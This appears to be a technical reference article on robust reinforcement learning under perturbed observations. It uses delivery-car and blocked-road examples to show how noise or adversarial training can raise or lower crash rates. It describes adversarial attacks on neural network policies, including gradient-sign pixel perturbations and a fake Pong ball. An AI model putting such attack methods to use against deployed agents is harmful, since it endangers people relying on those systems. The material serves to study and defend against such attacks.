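# Training reinforcement learning agents on perturbed observations: robustness to degraded sensing and the risk of hazardous actions

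## Acting on observations that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers apply it to games, robots, energy systems and driving. The agent has no direct access to its situation and relies on observations such as camera images, distance readings or position fixes, which can be noisy, faulty or deliberately falsified. One common remedy is to corrupt the observations during training, so that the agent practises on bad inputs before it is used.

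In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software handles reduced visibility, and its file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* names sun glare, fog and dust among the conditions, and quotes the regulator's finding that the software did not detect its impaired camera view until immediately before the crash. In crashes that emerged from Tesla's answers to the inquiry, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. The inquiry was still open on July 2, 2026, the date of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It concerns a complete driving system and does not isolate reinforcement learning, so it illustrates the danger of acting on degraded observations but does not test any remedy.

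A small delivery car might have a single sensor that measures the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, usually accurately but sometimes with an error of a metre or two. Training the car on deliberately wrong readings might help it drive better when the sensor is wrong. It might also change how readily the car takes dangerous actions, such as holding its speed when the obstacle may be closer than the reading suggests. These effects could go in opposite directions. The car may learn to discount unusual readings, including correct ones, or it may learn that errors have serious consequences and brake whenever there is doubt. Reasoning alone can't determine which will happen.

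### States, rewards and action values

The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the car's position and speed, and where the obstacle really stands. The observation is what reaches the agent, here a reading such as "11 metres". The agent answers with an action (brake, hold speed or accelerate), the situation moves on to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps a point for each metre travelled and a large deduction for a collision. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one delivery trip. Later rewards usually count for less:

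$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where τ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 give a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions, sometimes by assigning each action a probability. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the car needs 8 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between decisions. At a true gap of 11 metres, holding speed might have an action value of 55 and braking 40. At 9 metres, holding speed for one more step leaves too little room to stop, so holding might be worth −150 and braking 38. If the sensor reads 11 metres when the gap is 9, the agent uses the action values that are correct for 11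 metres, so it holds its speed and hits the obstacle.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), describes such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives observation x with probability O(x|s) when the state is s. The agent does better to use its recent history than its latest reading alone, because a sequence of 11, 11, 3 and 11 metres gives it more information than the 3 does. The usual practice is to base the policy on the history of observations, although Schott and colleagues use only the latest one in their formulas to keep the notation simple.

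### Noise, faults, weather and attacks

An observation perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that may crash into a wall because it plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position. They formalise the worst case as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary chooses the false observation.

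Observation errors behave differently depending on their cause. Random noise makes the reading jitter around the true gap, and averaging a few readings removes much of it. A sensor fault can freeze the reading at its last value or drop it altogether, and averaging does not help against an error that persists. Fog, glare or a change in brightness alters a whole camera image at once, often for minutes. In this reference, "degraded sensing" covers all of these unintended errors. It excludes deliberate attacks, in which an attacker looks for the alteration that does the most damage.

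How much that search adds became clear early. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained agents in four Atari games. Their method calculates, for each pixel, which direction of change would most weaken the network's preference for its favoured action, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

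Here η is the alteration added to the image x, and J is a loss that grows as the network moves away from the favoured action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the agents' performance by half or more in many cases, across all three training algorithms. A shift that small disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, so an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not use it. Attacks that changed a few pixels by large amounts did even more damage. In Pong, the best such alteration drew a fake ball below the real one.

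Random errors in observations reduce an agent's reward far less than deliberate attacks with the same limit on the size of each change. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its average reward fell from about 3,168 to 2,915 (8 per cent) under random alterations and to 734 (77 per cent) under the strongest attack.

In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that much of the work motivated by natural uncertainty assumes an adversary to mimic it. This substitution is sound within limits. An agent that is guaranteed a certain level of return against every alteration up to a given size is also guaranteed that level against random noise up to that size. The guarantee does not extend to dense fog, which changes an image by much more than the tiny amounts used in most attack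 experiments.

### Wrong readings and wrong effects

Research on robust reinforcement learning also covers perturbed actions and dynamics, and writers often cite its results as though they concerned faulty sensing. Schott and colleagues treat perturbed observations, actions and dynamics separately. With a perturbed action, a driving agent chooses a steering angle α and the wheels turn by α + ε. With perturbed dynamics, the same action has a different effect, for instance because the surrounding cars change speed or the road has less grip. A false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics change the outcome of a given decision.

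A car pushed off course by a faulty steering motor still receives a correct reading at the next step and can recover, so training with disturbed actions rewards recovery. If the car's sensors miss an obstacle, however, it cannot respond until it is too late. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also does not necessarily carry over to another. Schott and colleagues cite work by Erdem and Üre (2025) in which agents trained against a single type of adversary remained vulnerable to one that perturbed both observations and actions.

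This distinction affects how some of the most quotable safety results should be read. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports substantially fewer catastrophic events in a racing simulator for a risk-averse agent trained with a learned adversary than for agents trained without one. The adversary caused crashes by acting in one direction over many steps, and Schott and colleagues group the study with work on dynamics. The result is good evidence about training against an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions, but applying it to an obstacle sensor that gives wrong readings requires a separate argument.

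### Training on altered observations

Training on altered observations repeats a short loop, usually in a simulator, where the true state is available:

1. Observe: the simulator produces the correct reading for the current state, say 9 metres.
2. Alter: a noise generator or an adversary replaces it with another permitted reading, say 11 metres.
3. Act: the agent chooses an action from the altered reading, and the simulator applies that action to the true state, with the obstacle still 9 metres away.
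4. Update: the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better returns become more likely, and the loop begins again.

Noise training alters the agent's observations at random, while adversarial training chooses alterations to harm the agent or adds a penalty to the training objective as a substitute for them. Schott and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a fixed adversary may learn to beat that adversary but remain vulnerable to others. An adversary that keeps learning alongside the agent provides new challenges but can make training unstable.

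The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the adversary may present when the true state is s. Most experiments allow any observation in which no single component differs from the truth by more than ε:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\}$$

If ε is 2 metres, a true gap of 9 metres can be reported as anything from 7 to 11 metres. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 for Atari images, which is one step on an 8-bit brightness scale, and to 0.075 for Hopper, where the different measurements are put on a common scale. The set of allowed observations can also be discrete. In a grid world from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the adversary can report any of the four cells next to the agent's real one, which is enough to keep an agent from ever reaching its goal.

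The same set also gives the true states compatible with an observation. If the car has only a reading of 11 metres, the true gap may be anything from 9 to 13. Holding speed is safe at 10 metres or more and causes a collision at 9. In this reference, an action is hazardous if it causes serious harm in at least one true state compatible with the observation. Holding speed on a reading of 11 is therefore hazardous, even on the many occasions when it causes no collision. Braking is safe across the whole range, because the car needs only 8 metres to stop.

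The agent learns little from the perturbations if ε is too small, and it may be unable to learn the task if ε is too large. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent that must cope equally with every conceivable environment ends up giving all actions the same probability. A delivery car with this policy would be as likely to accelerate as to brake, so a larger perturbation set does not by itself make a policy safer.

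### Four things that people call risk

Papers on this subject use "risk" in several senses, and the delivery car can be risky in one sense and safe in another. One sense is variance of return, which measures how widely the scores of trips scatter around their average. A car that meets green lights on some days and red lights on others has a high variance even if it never hits anything.

Other researchers look at the average of the worst few outcomes. If 99 trips score 100 points and one scores −400, the mean is 95, but the worst one per cent averages −400. EPOpt, a training method in the survey by Schott and colleagues, runs a batch of episodes and updates the agent only on those with the lowest returns. A low return doesn't necessarily mean that a trip was dangerous, though, because the car may have scored badly after sitting in a traffic jam.

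Safety violations need to be counted separately from reward. Researchers define a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, and limit it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) applies this approach by requiring the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost at or below a threshold κ, even when an adversary alters its observations.

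Extreme control outputs, such as full throttle or a sudden turn of the wheel, are a poor guide to danger. Some engineers worry about these outputs, which wear out machinery and can unsettle a vehicle. But emergency braking is an extreme output and is often the safest choice available, while holding speed, the mildest of the car's three actions, causes the collision at 9 metres. Whether training makes agents more prone to dangerous actions has to be judged by safety violations and the hazardous actions that lead to them, rather than by lower variance or smoother steering.

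### How a high return can hide collisions

An agent that maximises return will take a hazardous action if the gains outweigh the losses on average. Suppose that when the sensor reads 11 metres, the gap is wide enough 95 per cent of the time and only 9 metres in the remaining 5 per cent. With the action values from before, the expected value of each choice is:

- holding speed: 0.95 × 55 + 0.05 × (−150) = 44.75
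- braking: 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 38 = 39.9

A car that has learned these odds perfectly from training on realistically noisy readings holds its speed. It earns more reward than a car that brakes, and it collides on one such reading in twenty. Training has worked as intended, but the reward penalizes collisions too lightly. Braking is the better choice only if the value of holding speed at 9 metres is below −247.

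Discounting can make this worse. With γ = 0.9, a 200-point deduction fifty steps from now lowers today's return by only about one point. Many benchmark tasks don't measure harm separately, and they reward a robot mainly for moving forward. A low safety cost can also mislead, since a car that never drives has no collisions. A policy that gives up reward to avoid possible hazards is conservative, and judging whether the sacrifice was worthwhile requires both the reward and the safety cost.

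### A comparison that would answer the question about danger

A direct test would train two copies of one agent, one on clean observations and the other on altered ones, with the same network, learning algorithm, reward and amount of training. The experimenters would then give both copies the same uncertain inputs and count each copy's hazardous actions, using the true state from the simulator to identify them.

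Giving both copies the same inputs is difficult. An attack tailored to an agent's own network produces different false readings for each copy. The two also drive differently, so a copy that slows down early meets fewer narrow gaps and has fewer chances to do something dangerous. The experimenters could therefore take two measurements. First, they could show both copies a fixed set of ambiguous readings and record how often each one holds its speed, which isolates readiness to take the hazardous action. Second, they could let both complete full trips and count collisions, which captures the benefits of slowing down in time. If the trained copy held its speed more often on ambiguous readings yet had fewer collisions overall, experimenters who counted only collisions would miss the first result.

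Reinforcement learning gives different results from run to run, so comparing a single pair of agents proves little. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained their main Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid agents at least 15 times each. A third agent, trained on random noise of the same magnitude, would help show whether any change in behaviour came from the adversary or from imperfect readings in general.

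Published studies contain parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues compare agents with and without special training under the same types of attack, but they score the agents by reward. For the Atari games, they also report how many actions provably stay the same under any permitted alteration. This measures consistency, so a car that holds its speed on every reading from 7 to 11 metres would get a perfect score whether or not holding its speed is safe. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* counts catastrophes, but its disturbances act through the controls rather than the observations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* comes closer because it combines false observations with a safety cost separate from reward. However, that cost records harm across a whole episode, so hazardous choices that happened to end well would have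 to be counted separately.

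## What theory predicts for an agent that cannot trust its sensors

For a problem small enough to solve on paper, one can calculate the policy that training is meant to produce and exactly how often it crashes. These calculations show that training on false observations could make an agent more dangerous, even if the training worked perfectly. It could also make the agent so cautious that it never moves. The outcome depends on the error rate, the penalty for a crash and how the designers define "the worst case". The calculations don't show how a large neural network will behave.

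### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues define an SA-MDP by six items, (S, A, B, R, p, γ). Five of them make up an ordinary Markov decision process: the states S, the actions A, the reward R for each step, the discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sixth, B, gives each state s a perturbation set B(s). When the true state is s, an adversary ν picks a false state ν(s) from B(s). The agent then chooses action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true state s and the action a.

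Their analysis assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule, so that the same true state always produces the same false observation. For a given policy and a given adversary, the value of a state (the return the agent can expect from there) satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses it through the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$\tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = E\big[\,r + \gamma\, \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\,\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot|\nu(s)), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)$$

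Here r is the reward for the step, E is the average over everything random, and ∼ means "drawn from". This equation differs from the ordinary one only in that the policy uses ν(s), while everything else still uses s. For example, the delivery car acts on a reading of 11 metres when the actual gap is 9 metres.

To find a given policy's worst-case value, Zhang and colleagues replace ν(s) with whichever observation in B(s) gives the lowest value. They prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to that worst-case value. Finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's actions are the false observations and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Evaluating a given policy is therefore manageable, but finding the best policy is much harder because sometimes no best policy exists.

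### A problem with no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that does at least as well as every other policy in every state. That policy can be stationary, meaning it depends only on the current observation, and it needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that neither property is guaranteed when an adversary controls the observations.

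The states form a circle, and at each step the agent either stays or moves on to the next state. It earns 1 point for leaving S₁, for staying in S₂ or for staying in S₃, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. (The appendix mislabels some of the moves in its list of transitions, but the values it reports fit this description.)

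| Policy | Value in S₁ | Value in S₂ | Value in S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃, accurate observations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy against the strongest adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is perfect with accurate observations earns nothing against the adversary, which shows it S₂ when it is in S₁ and S₁ when it is anywhere else. The bottom three policies ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot affect them. The coin-toss policy beats every deterministic policy in S₁.

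No policy has the best value in all three states. To earn 100 in S₂ and S₃, the agent must always stay when it observes either of them. If it ever moves on observing S₁, the adversary can show it S₁ while it is in S₂ or S₃, which lowers its value there below 100. If it never moves on observing S₁, it earns nothing in S₁, where the coin toss would earn 50.

This is less of an obstacle in practice, because training maximises an average over starting states. If episodes begin in each state equally often, always staying averages about 67 and the coin toss averages 50. But maximising the average also determines which states the agent does badly in. If S₁ were the state in which people get hurt, a good average would hide the agent's poor performance there.

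Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are rare. They limit the adversary to false observations whose best action is the same as in the true state. They prove that under this limit, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one against the strongest adversary, so an agent can be robust without performing worse on accurate observations. They also argue that in complex tasks with small perturbations, the limit excludes only a tiny part of the state space. For the delivery car, that part consists of gaps close to 10 metres, where the best action changes from braking to holding speed. A false reading there can cause a collision, so this small part of the state space may account for most of the danger.

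Zhang and colleagues also limit how much harm an adversary can do to a policy whose actions barely depend on the perturbation:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

The left side is the largest loss of value that the strongest adversary, ν*, can cause. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities on the true and the false observation, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. This result is the basis for training with a smoothness penalty, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still uses the same maximum distance.

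The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, α is 19,802, but no policy in the three-state example can lose more than 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. It also compares a policy only with its own performance on unperturbed observations, so it reflects consistency rather than safety, as does the Atari count of unchanged actions.

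### Sensors with fixed error rates

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the observation probabilities O stay fixed. They may depend on the last action as well as the state, but nobody adjusts them to exploit the agent's policy. An agent that knows these probabilities can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, use the standard update. In the notation above, after action a and observation x it is:

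$$b'(s') \propto O(x|s',a) \sum_{s} p(s'|s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the last action, and the factor O raises the probability of states that often produce observation x. The ∝ sign means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

An agent has no reliable O when an adversary responds to its policy. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) points out that the attacker's rule keeps changing during training and is unknown to the agent afterwards. If the rule is fixed, even if it is random, the problem becomes a POMDP again, as *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) notes. An ideal agent trained with noise therefore learns how often its sensor is wrong and acts on those probabilities, whereas in adversarial training the probabilities change whenever the policy does.

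Real degraded sensing often lies in between, because a worn or badly calibrated sensor has error rates that are unknown to its designers but don't respond to the agent. Kraske and colleagues take a finished policy and ask how far the observation probabilities can drift before its value falls below a chosen threshold. In their "sticky" version, the drift depends on the state and action but doesn't change over time, as with a miscalibrated camera. In the "non-sticky" version, it may also depend on the history, which allows errors that exploit the agent's memory. Allowing more drift never raises the worst-case value, so they can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

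### A road that is sometimes blocked

The following example is illustrative and does not come from a published study. An obstacle blocks a road on 5 per cent of trips. An agent that goes earns 10 points if the road is clear and loses 100 if it is blocked, while an agent that stops loses 1 point either way. Before choosing, the agent receives a sensor reading of "clear" or "blocked". If the sensor is perfect, the best policy is to go when the reading is "clear" and stop when it is "blocked", which earns an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1) = 9.45 points per trip and causes no crashes.

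Now suppose that the sensor is wrong on 40 per cent of trips, whatever the true state of the road. An agent that still obeys it gets these results:

| Road | Reading | Share of trips | Action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 57% | Go | +10 |
| Clear | Blocked | 38% | Stop | −1 |
| Blocked | Clear | 2% | Go | −100 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 3% | Stop | −1 |

The agent averages 5.7 − 0.38 − 2 − 0.03 = 3.29 points per trip and crashes on 2 per cent of trips. An agent that always goes averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points and crashes on 5 per cent.

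An agent trained for return on these noisy readings therefore learns to ignore them. It gets a higher return than the agent that obeys them, but it also crashes two and a half times as often. A benchmark that reports only reward would record noise training as an improvement. If someone later repairs the sensor, the noise-trained agent still crashes on 5 per cent of trips, whereas an agent that obeyed the readings would not crash.

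The explanation lies in how little a warning means when the sensor is this bad. If q is the probability that the road is blocked, going is better than stopping when

$$10(1-q) - 100q > -1$$

which holds for any q below 10 per cent. Of the 41 per cent of trips with a reading of "blocked", the road really is blocked on only 3, so q is 3/41, or 7.3 per cent. The warning has raised the danger from 5 per cent to 7.3, and the reward makes that a risk worth taking.

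With an error rate e, obeying the sensor earns

$$0.95\,[10(1-e) - e] + 0.05\,[-100e - (1-e)] = 9.45 - 15.4e$$

This equals the 4.5 points from always going when e = 4.95/15.4, or about 32 per cent. As the error rate rises past this point, the best policy switches from following the sensor to ignoring it, and crashes jump from 1.6 to 5 per cent of trips. The return hardly changes, so a designer who looked only at scores could triple the crash rate with a slightly noisier training set and not notice.

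### Worst observations and worst states

Designers who want robustness often train for the worst case instead of the average, and this can mean two incompatible things. Under the worst case over observations, the adversary knows whether the road is blocked and shows the agent the more harmful reading. Sun and Zheng describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the agent) commits to a policy and the other (the attacker) responds to it. Under the worst case over states, the agent looks at its reading, considers every true state that could have produced it and assumes the most harmful one. The pessimistic rule in their algorithm has this form:

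$$\pi(\hat{s}) = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in B(\hat{s})} Q(s,a)$$

Here ŝ is the observation. For each action, the agent finds the lowest action value over the states compatible with ŝ, then takes the action for which this value is highest. The full algorithm applies this rule while training against a Stackelberg attacker.

Suppose the adversary on the blocked road may show either reading at any time. If the agent obeys the reading, the adversary always shows the wrong one. The agent then stops on every clear trip and crashes on every blocked one, for an average of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−100) = −5.95. Always going still earns 4.5, because the adversary can't influence an agent that ignores the reading, and always stopping earns −1. Choosing at random doesn't beat 4.5. The policy with the best worst-case average is therefore to go every time, even though this gives the highest crash rate possible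 in this problem.

An agent that plans for the worst case over states treats both road states as possible, whichever reading it gets. It could lose 100 points by going but at most 1 by stopping, so it always stops. The two agents therefore take opposite actions on every trip, even though designers could describe either one as "trained for the worst case".

The two agents differ in how they treat the 5 per cent chance that the road is blocked. The agent facing the worst observations still weights a crash by that chance, so the crash has little effect on its average reward, while the agent facing the worst states ignores how rare a blocked road is. Both agents would stop if the crash penalty were large enough. With a penalty of C points, always going earns 9.5 − 0.05C, which falls below −1 when C exceeds 210.

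Another remedy is to limit crashes directly. The adversary would then try to cause as many crashes as possible. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* constructs such an adversary by rewarding it with the agent's safety cost. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent of trips. Whenever the road is blocked, the adversary shows the reading on which the agent is more likely to go, so the agent can go at most 0.02/0.05 = 40 per cent of the time on either reading. Whenever the road is clear, an adversary that wants to lower the return shows the other reading. The agent does best to go 40 per cent of the time on both readings, which earns an average of 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.2 points.

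| Policy | Perfect sensor | Sensor wrong 40% of the time | Adversary that minimises return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the sensor | 9.45 points, 0% crashes | 3.29 points, 2% crashes | −5.95 points, 5% crashes |
| Always go | 4.5 points, 5% crashes | 4.5 points, 5% crashes | 4.5 points, 5% crashes |
| Go 40% of the time | 1.2 points, 2% crashes | 1.2 points, 2% crashes | 1.2 points, 2% crashes |
| Always stop | −1 point, 0% crashes | −1 point, 0% crashes | −1 point, 0% crashes |

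An agent protected against a free adversary earns fewer points than it could if nobody is attacking. With random errors of 40 per cent, an agent that follows the sensor also meets the 2 per cent limit, and it earns 3.29 points, compared with 1.2 for the protected agent.

### How training could lead to hazardous actions

Zhang and colleagues don't analyse hazardous actions separately from return. The three mechanisms described here are inferences from their definitions and from simple calculations.

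The most direct is the one in the road example, where the agent learns to discount unreliable warnings. This effect becomes stronger as hazards become rarer. If an obstacle blocks the road on only 1 per cent of trips and the penalty is still 100 points, the agent starts to ignore its sensor at an error rate of about 8 per cent instead of 32. At that point the crash rate jumps from roughly 0.08 per cent of trips to 1 per cent. Most serious accidents are rare, so this is a problem for anyone who trains on realistic frequencies with a modest penalty.

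Noise can also bring the values of different actions so close together that small errors in the agent's estimates decide between them, which makes its behaviour erratic but only sometimes more dangerous. With a perfect sensor, stopping at a warning is better than going by 99 points. The advantage falls to about 8 points when the sensor's error rate is 20 per cent, and to about 1 point at 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, a neural network that misjudges the value of either action by little more than a point will go when it should stop, and the crash rate rises from 1.5 to 5 per cent. At 35 per cent, going is better by about 1.2 points, and a similar misjudgement makes the agent stop instead.

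Action values that are accurate on average do not guarantee robustness to perturbed observations. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which the average error can be arbitrarily small, yet almost every state still has a nearby observation that triggers a wrong action. Keeping the largest single error small prevents this in their example, but ordinary training minimises an average error.

Finally, training might favour extreme actions because false observations are less likely to change them. If a simulator clips motor commands to between −1 and 1, a false observation that lowers the network's output from 3 to 2 leaves the motor at full power, while one that lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 reverses the motor. An agent trained to behave consistently could therefore learn to give commands far beyond the limits. At a junction, a car with unreliable estimates of when crossing traffic will arrive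 might learn to use full throttle because that got it across in every training case. If the real sensor error is larger than the training allowed for, full throttle can end in a collision.

For observation errors this mechanism has the weakest support of the three, and simple calculations often point the other way. Suppose that a car's offset from the centre of its lane varies around zero with variance σ², that its reading adds independent noise with variance n², and that it corrects by k times the reading. The expected squared offset that remains is (1 − k)²σ² + k²n², which is smallest when

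$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n^2}$$

With a perfect sensor, k = 1 and the best correction is a full one. If the noise is as large as the real variation, the best correction is half as strong, so the car should steer more gently when its readings are noisy. Steering hard against a disturbance makes more sense when something is pushing the car than when the car is misreading its position.

### How the same training could make an agent cautious

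A higher crash penalty is enough to reverse the result of noise training. With the sensor wrong 40 per cent of the time, the best policy for different values of the penalty C is:

- C below about 140: always go, with crashes on 5 per cent of trips
- C between about 140 and 314: obey the sensor, with crashes on 2 per cent
- C above about 314: always stop, with no crashes

An agent trained on a perfect sensor acts on its readings at any of these penalties, and if the sensor then deteriorates, the agent crashes on 2 per cent of trips. Training on noisy observations would make the agent more dangerous in the lowest penalty range, make no difference in the middle range, and make it safer but useless in the highest. The theory shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur. To know which range a real system falls into, one would need to know its error rates, how often hazards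 occur, the effective penalty for harm and how close training gets to the best policy.

Besides going or stopping, an agent that acts over many steps can prepare so that a false reading does less damage. The delivery car needs 8 metres to stop but only about 2 at half the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the lower speed, misreading a 9-metre gap as 11 metres is harmless. An agent trained with false readings therefore has a reason to slow down early if the penalty for collisions is large enough, whereas one trained on accurate readings can safely wait until the last moment.

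Memory also helps. Suppose the agent on the blocked road can take two readings, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of being wrong. After two warnings, its belief that the road is blocked rises to 10.6 per cent, just over the 10 per cent at which stopping becomes the better choice. The best policy is then to stop after two warnings and go otherwise. This policy earns 4.61 points and crashes on 3.2 per cent of trips, so it earns more and crashes less often than always going.

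Sun and Zheng's agent uses history without needing known error rates. It keeps a set of possible true states. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached and discards those that are incompatible with the new reading. If the delivery car measures a gap of 14 metres, with an error of at most 2, the true gap is between 12 and 16. After the car has driven 2 metres towards a stationary obstacle, the gap must be between 10 and 14. If the next reading is 11, that reading alone would allow anything from 9 to 13 metres, and a pessimistic agent would brake. Together, the two readings narrow the range to 10 to 13 metres, where holding speed is safe, so the agent avoids braking needlessly. The method depends on the assumed error limit, because a single reading with a larger error can eliminate the true state from the set.

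### Whether robustness amounts to risk aversion

According to a well-known argument, robust agents must be cautious because robustness and risk aversion are mathematically the same thing. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves a version of this for problems in which the agent sees the true state but doesn't know the exact probabilities of what will follow. Here, a robust agent prepares for the worst probabilities within a given set, while a risk-averse agent knows the probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight. For suitable choices of the set and the weighting, both agents have the same best action in every state.

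In his simplest case, the true probability of an outcome can be at most 1/α times its assumed probability. Take the blocked road without a sensor and let α be 0.25. The chance of an obstacle may then be as high as 20 per cent instead of 5, and in that worst case going earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points. A risk-averse agent might instead look at the average of the worst quarter of trips, which includes all the crashes and enough successful trips to make up the rest:

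$$\frac{0.05 \times (-100) + 0.20 \times 10}{0.25} = -12$$

The two calculations give the same result, and both agents stop. In problems with several steps, the equivalence holds if the risk-averse agent applies its risk measure again at each step instead of once to the total.

Osogami's other main result concerns agents that minimise the expected exponential of their cost, which makes large losses count disproportionately. If Y is the cost, q₀ the assumed probabilities and θ the degree of risk aversion, the underlying identity is

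$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E_{q_0}\left[e^{\theta Y}\right] = \max_q \left\{E_q[Y] - \frac{1}{\theta} KL(q\|q_0)\right\}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities q depart from q₀. (Osogami prints the weight on this term as the risk parameter, but the standard identity uses its reciprocal.) The right side describes a robust agent that considers every alternative q but gives less weight to those further from q₀. A later paper, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, links the average of the worst outcomes to the worst case under a fixed budget of model errors.

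It is tempting to apply all this to false observations, and for a single fixed policy one can. Zhang and colleagues show that if the adversary presents ŝ in state s, the chance of reaching s′ is

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)$$

The policy π appears in the formula, so the adversary's options change when the policy does, even though from the outside the perturbation looks just like a change in the dynamics. For example, if an agent ignores its sensor, false readings can't affect its actions. Osogami's sets depend only on the assumed probabilities, so they are the same whatever the agent does.

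The road example shows that the equivalence fails for the worst case over observations. With the original penalty of 100 points, the agent that is most robust to false readings always goes, while an agent judged on its worst quarter of trips does better by stopping. The policy most robust to false observations is therefore also the one with the most crashes, so a high robust score is not by itself evidence of caution.

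A similar equivalence does hold for uncertainty about the true state. Suppose again that the sensor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and that the agent allows for the probability of an obstacle being up to twice what it believes. After a warning, that probability could be 14.6 per cent instead of 7.3, so the agent stops. After a "clear" reading, it could be 6.8 per cent instead of 3.4, so the agent goes. This mildly risk-averse agent follows its sensor and crashes on 2 per cent of trips, while an agent that trusts its belief completely always goes. An agent that allows for three times the probability stops even on "clear". As this allowance grows, the agent approaches the worst case over states, where it puts all its probability on the most harmful state. The argument works because the agent's present action can't alter its present belief. Over many steps, earlier actions influence later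 observations and beliefs, so this one-step calculation doesn't prove that the equivalence still holds.

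## Benchmark results for training on noise, attacked inputs and smoothness penalties

The blocked-road calculations assume that training finds the best policy, so only experiments can show what training on altered observations achieves in large neural networks. The simplest methods add random noise to the observations, compute an attack from the agent's own network, or penalise the agent for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. None of these methods needs a second network to act as the opponent. The standard tests score all of them by return.

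### Early training on noise and gradient attacks

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retrained an agent that had already mastered Pong, an Atari table-tennis game. During retraining they altered every frame with either random noise or the gradient attack that Huang and colleagues also used. They then stopped training and attacked the agent with gradient alterations of several sizes. Retraining on strong enough alterations of either kind made the agent more resistant to these attacks, though retraining on the gradient attack looked more effective than retraining on noise. An agent retrained on alterations of one size also withstood larger and smaller ones. The evidence comes from one simple game and one weak attack, and Kos and Song call it preliminary.

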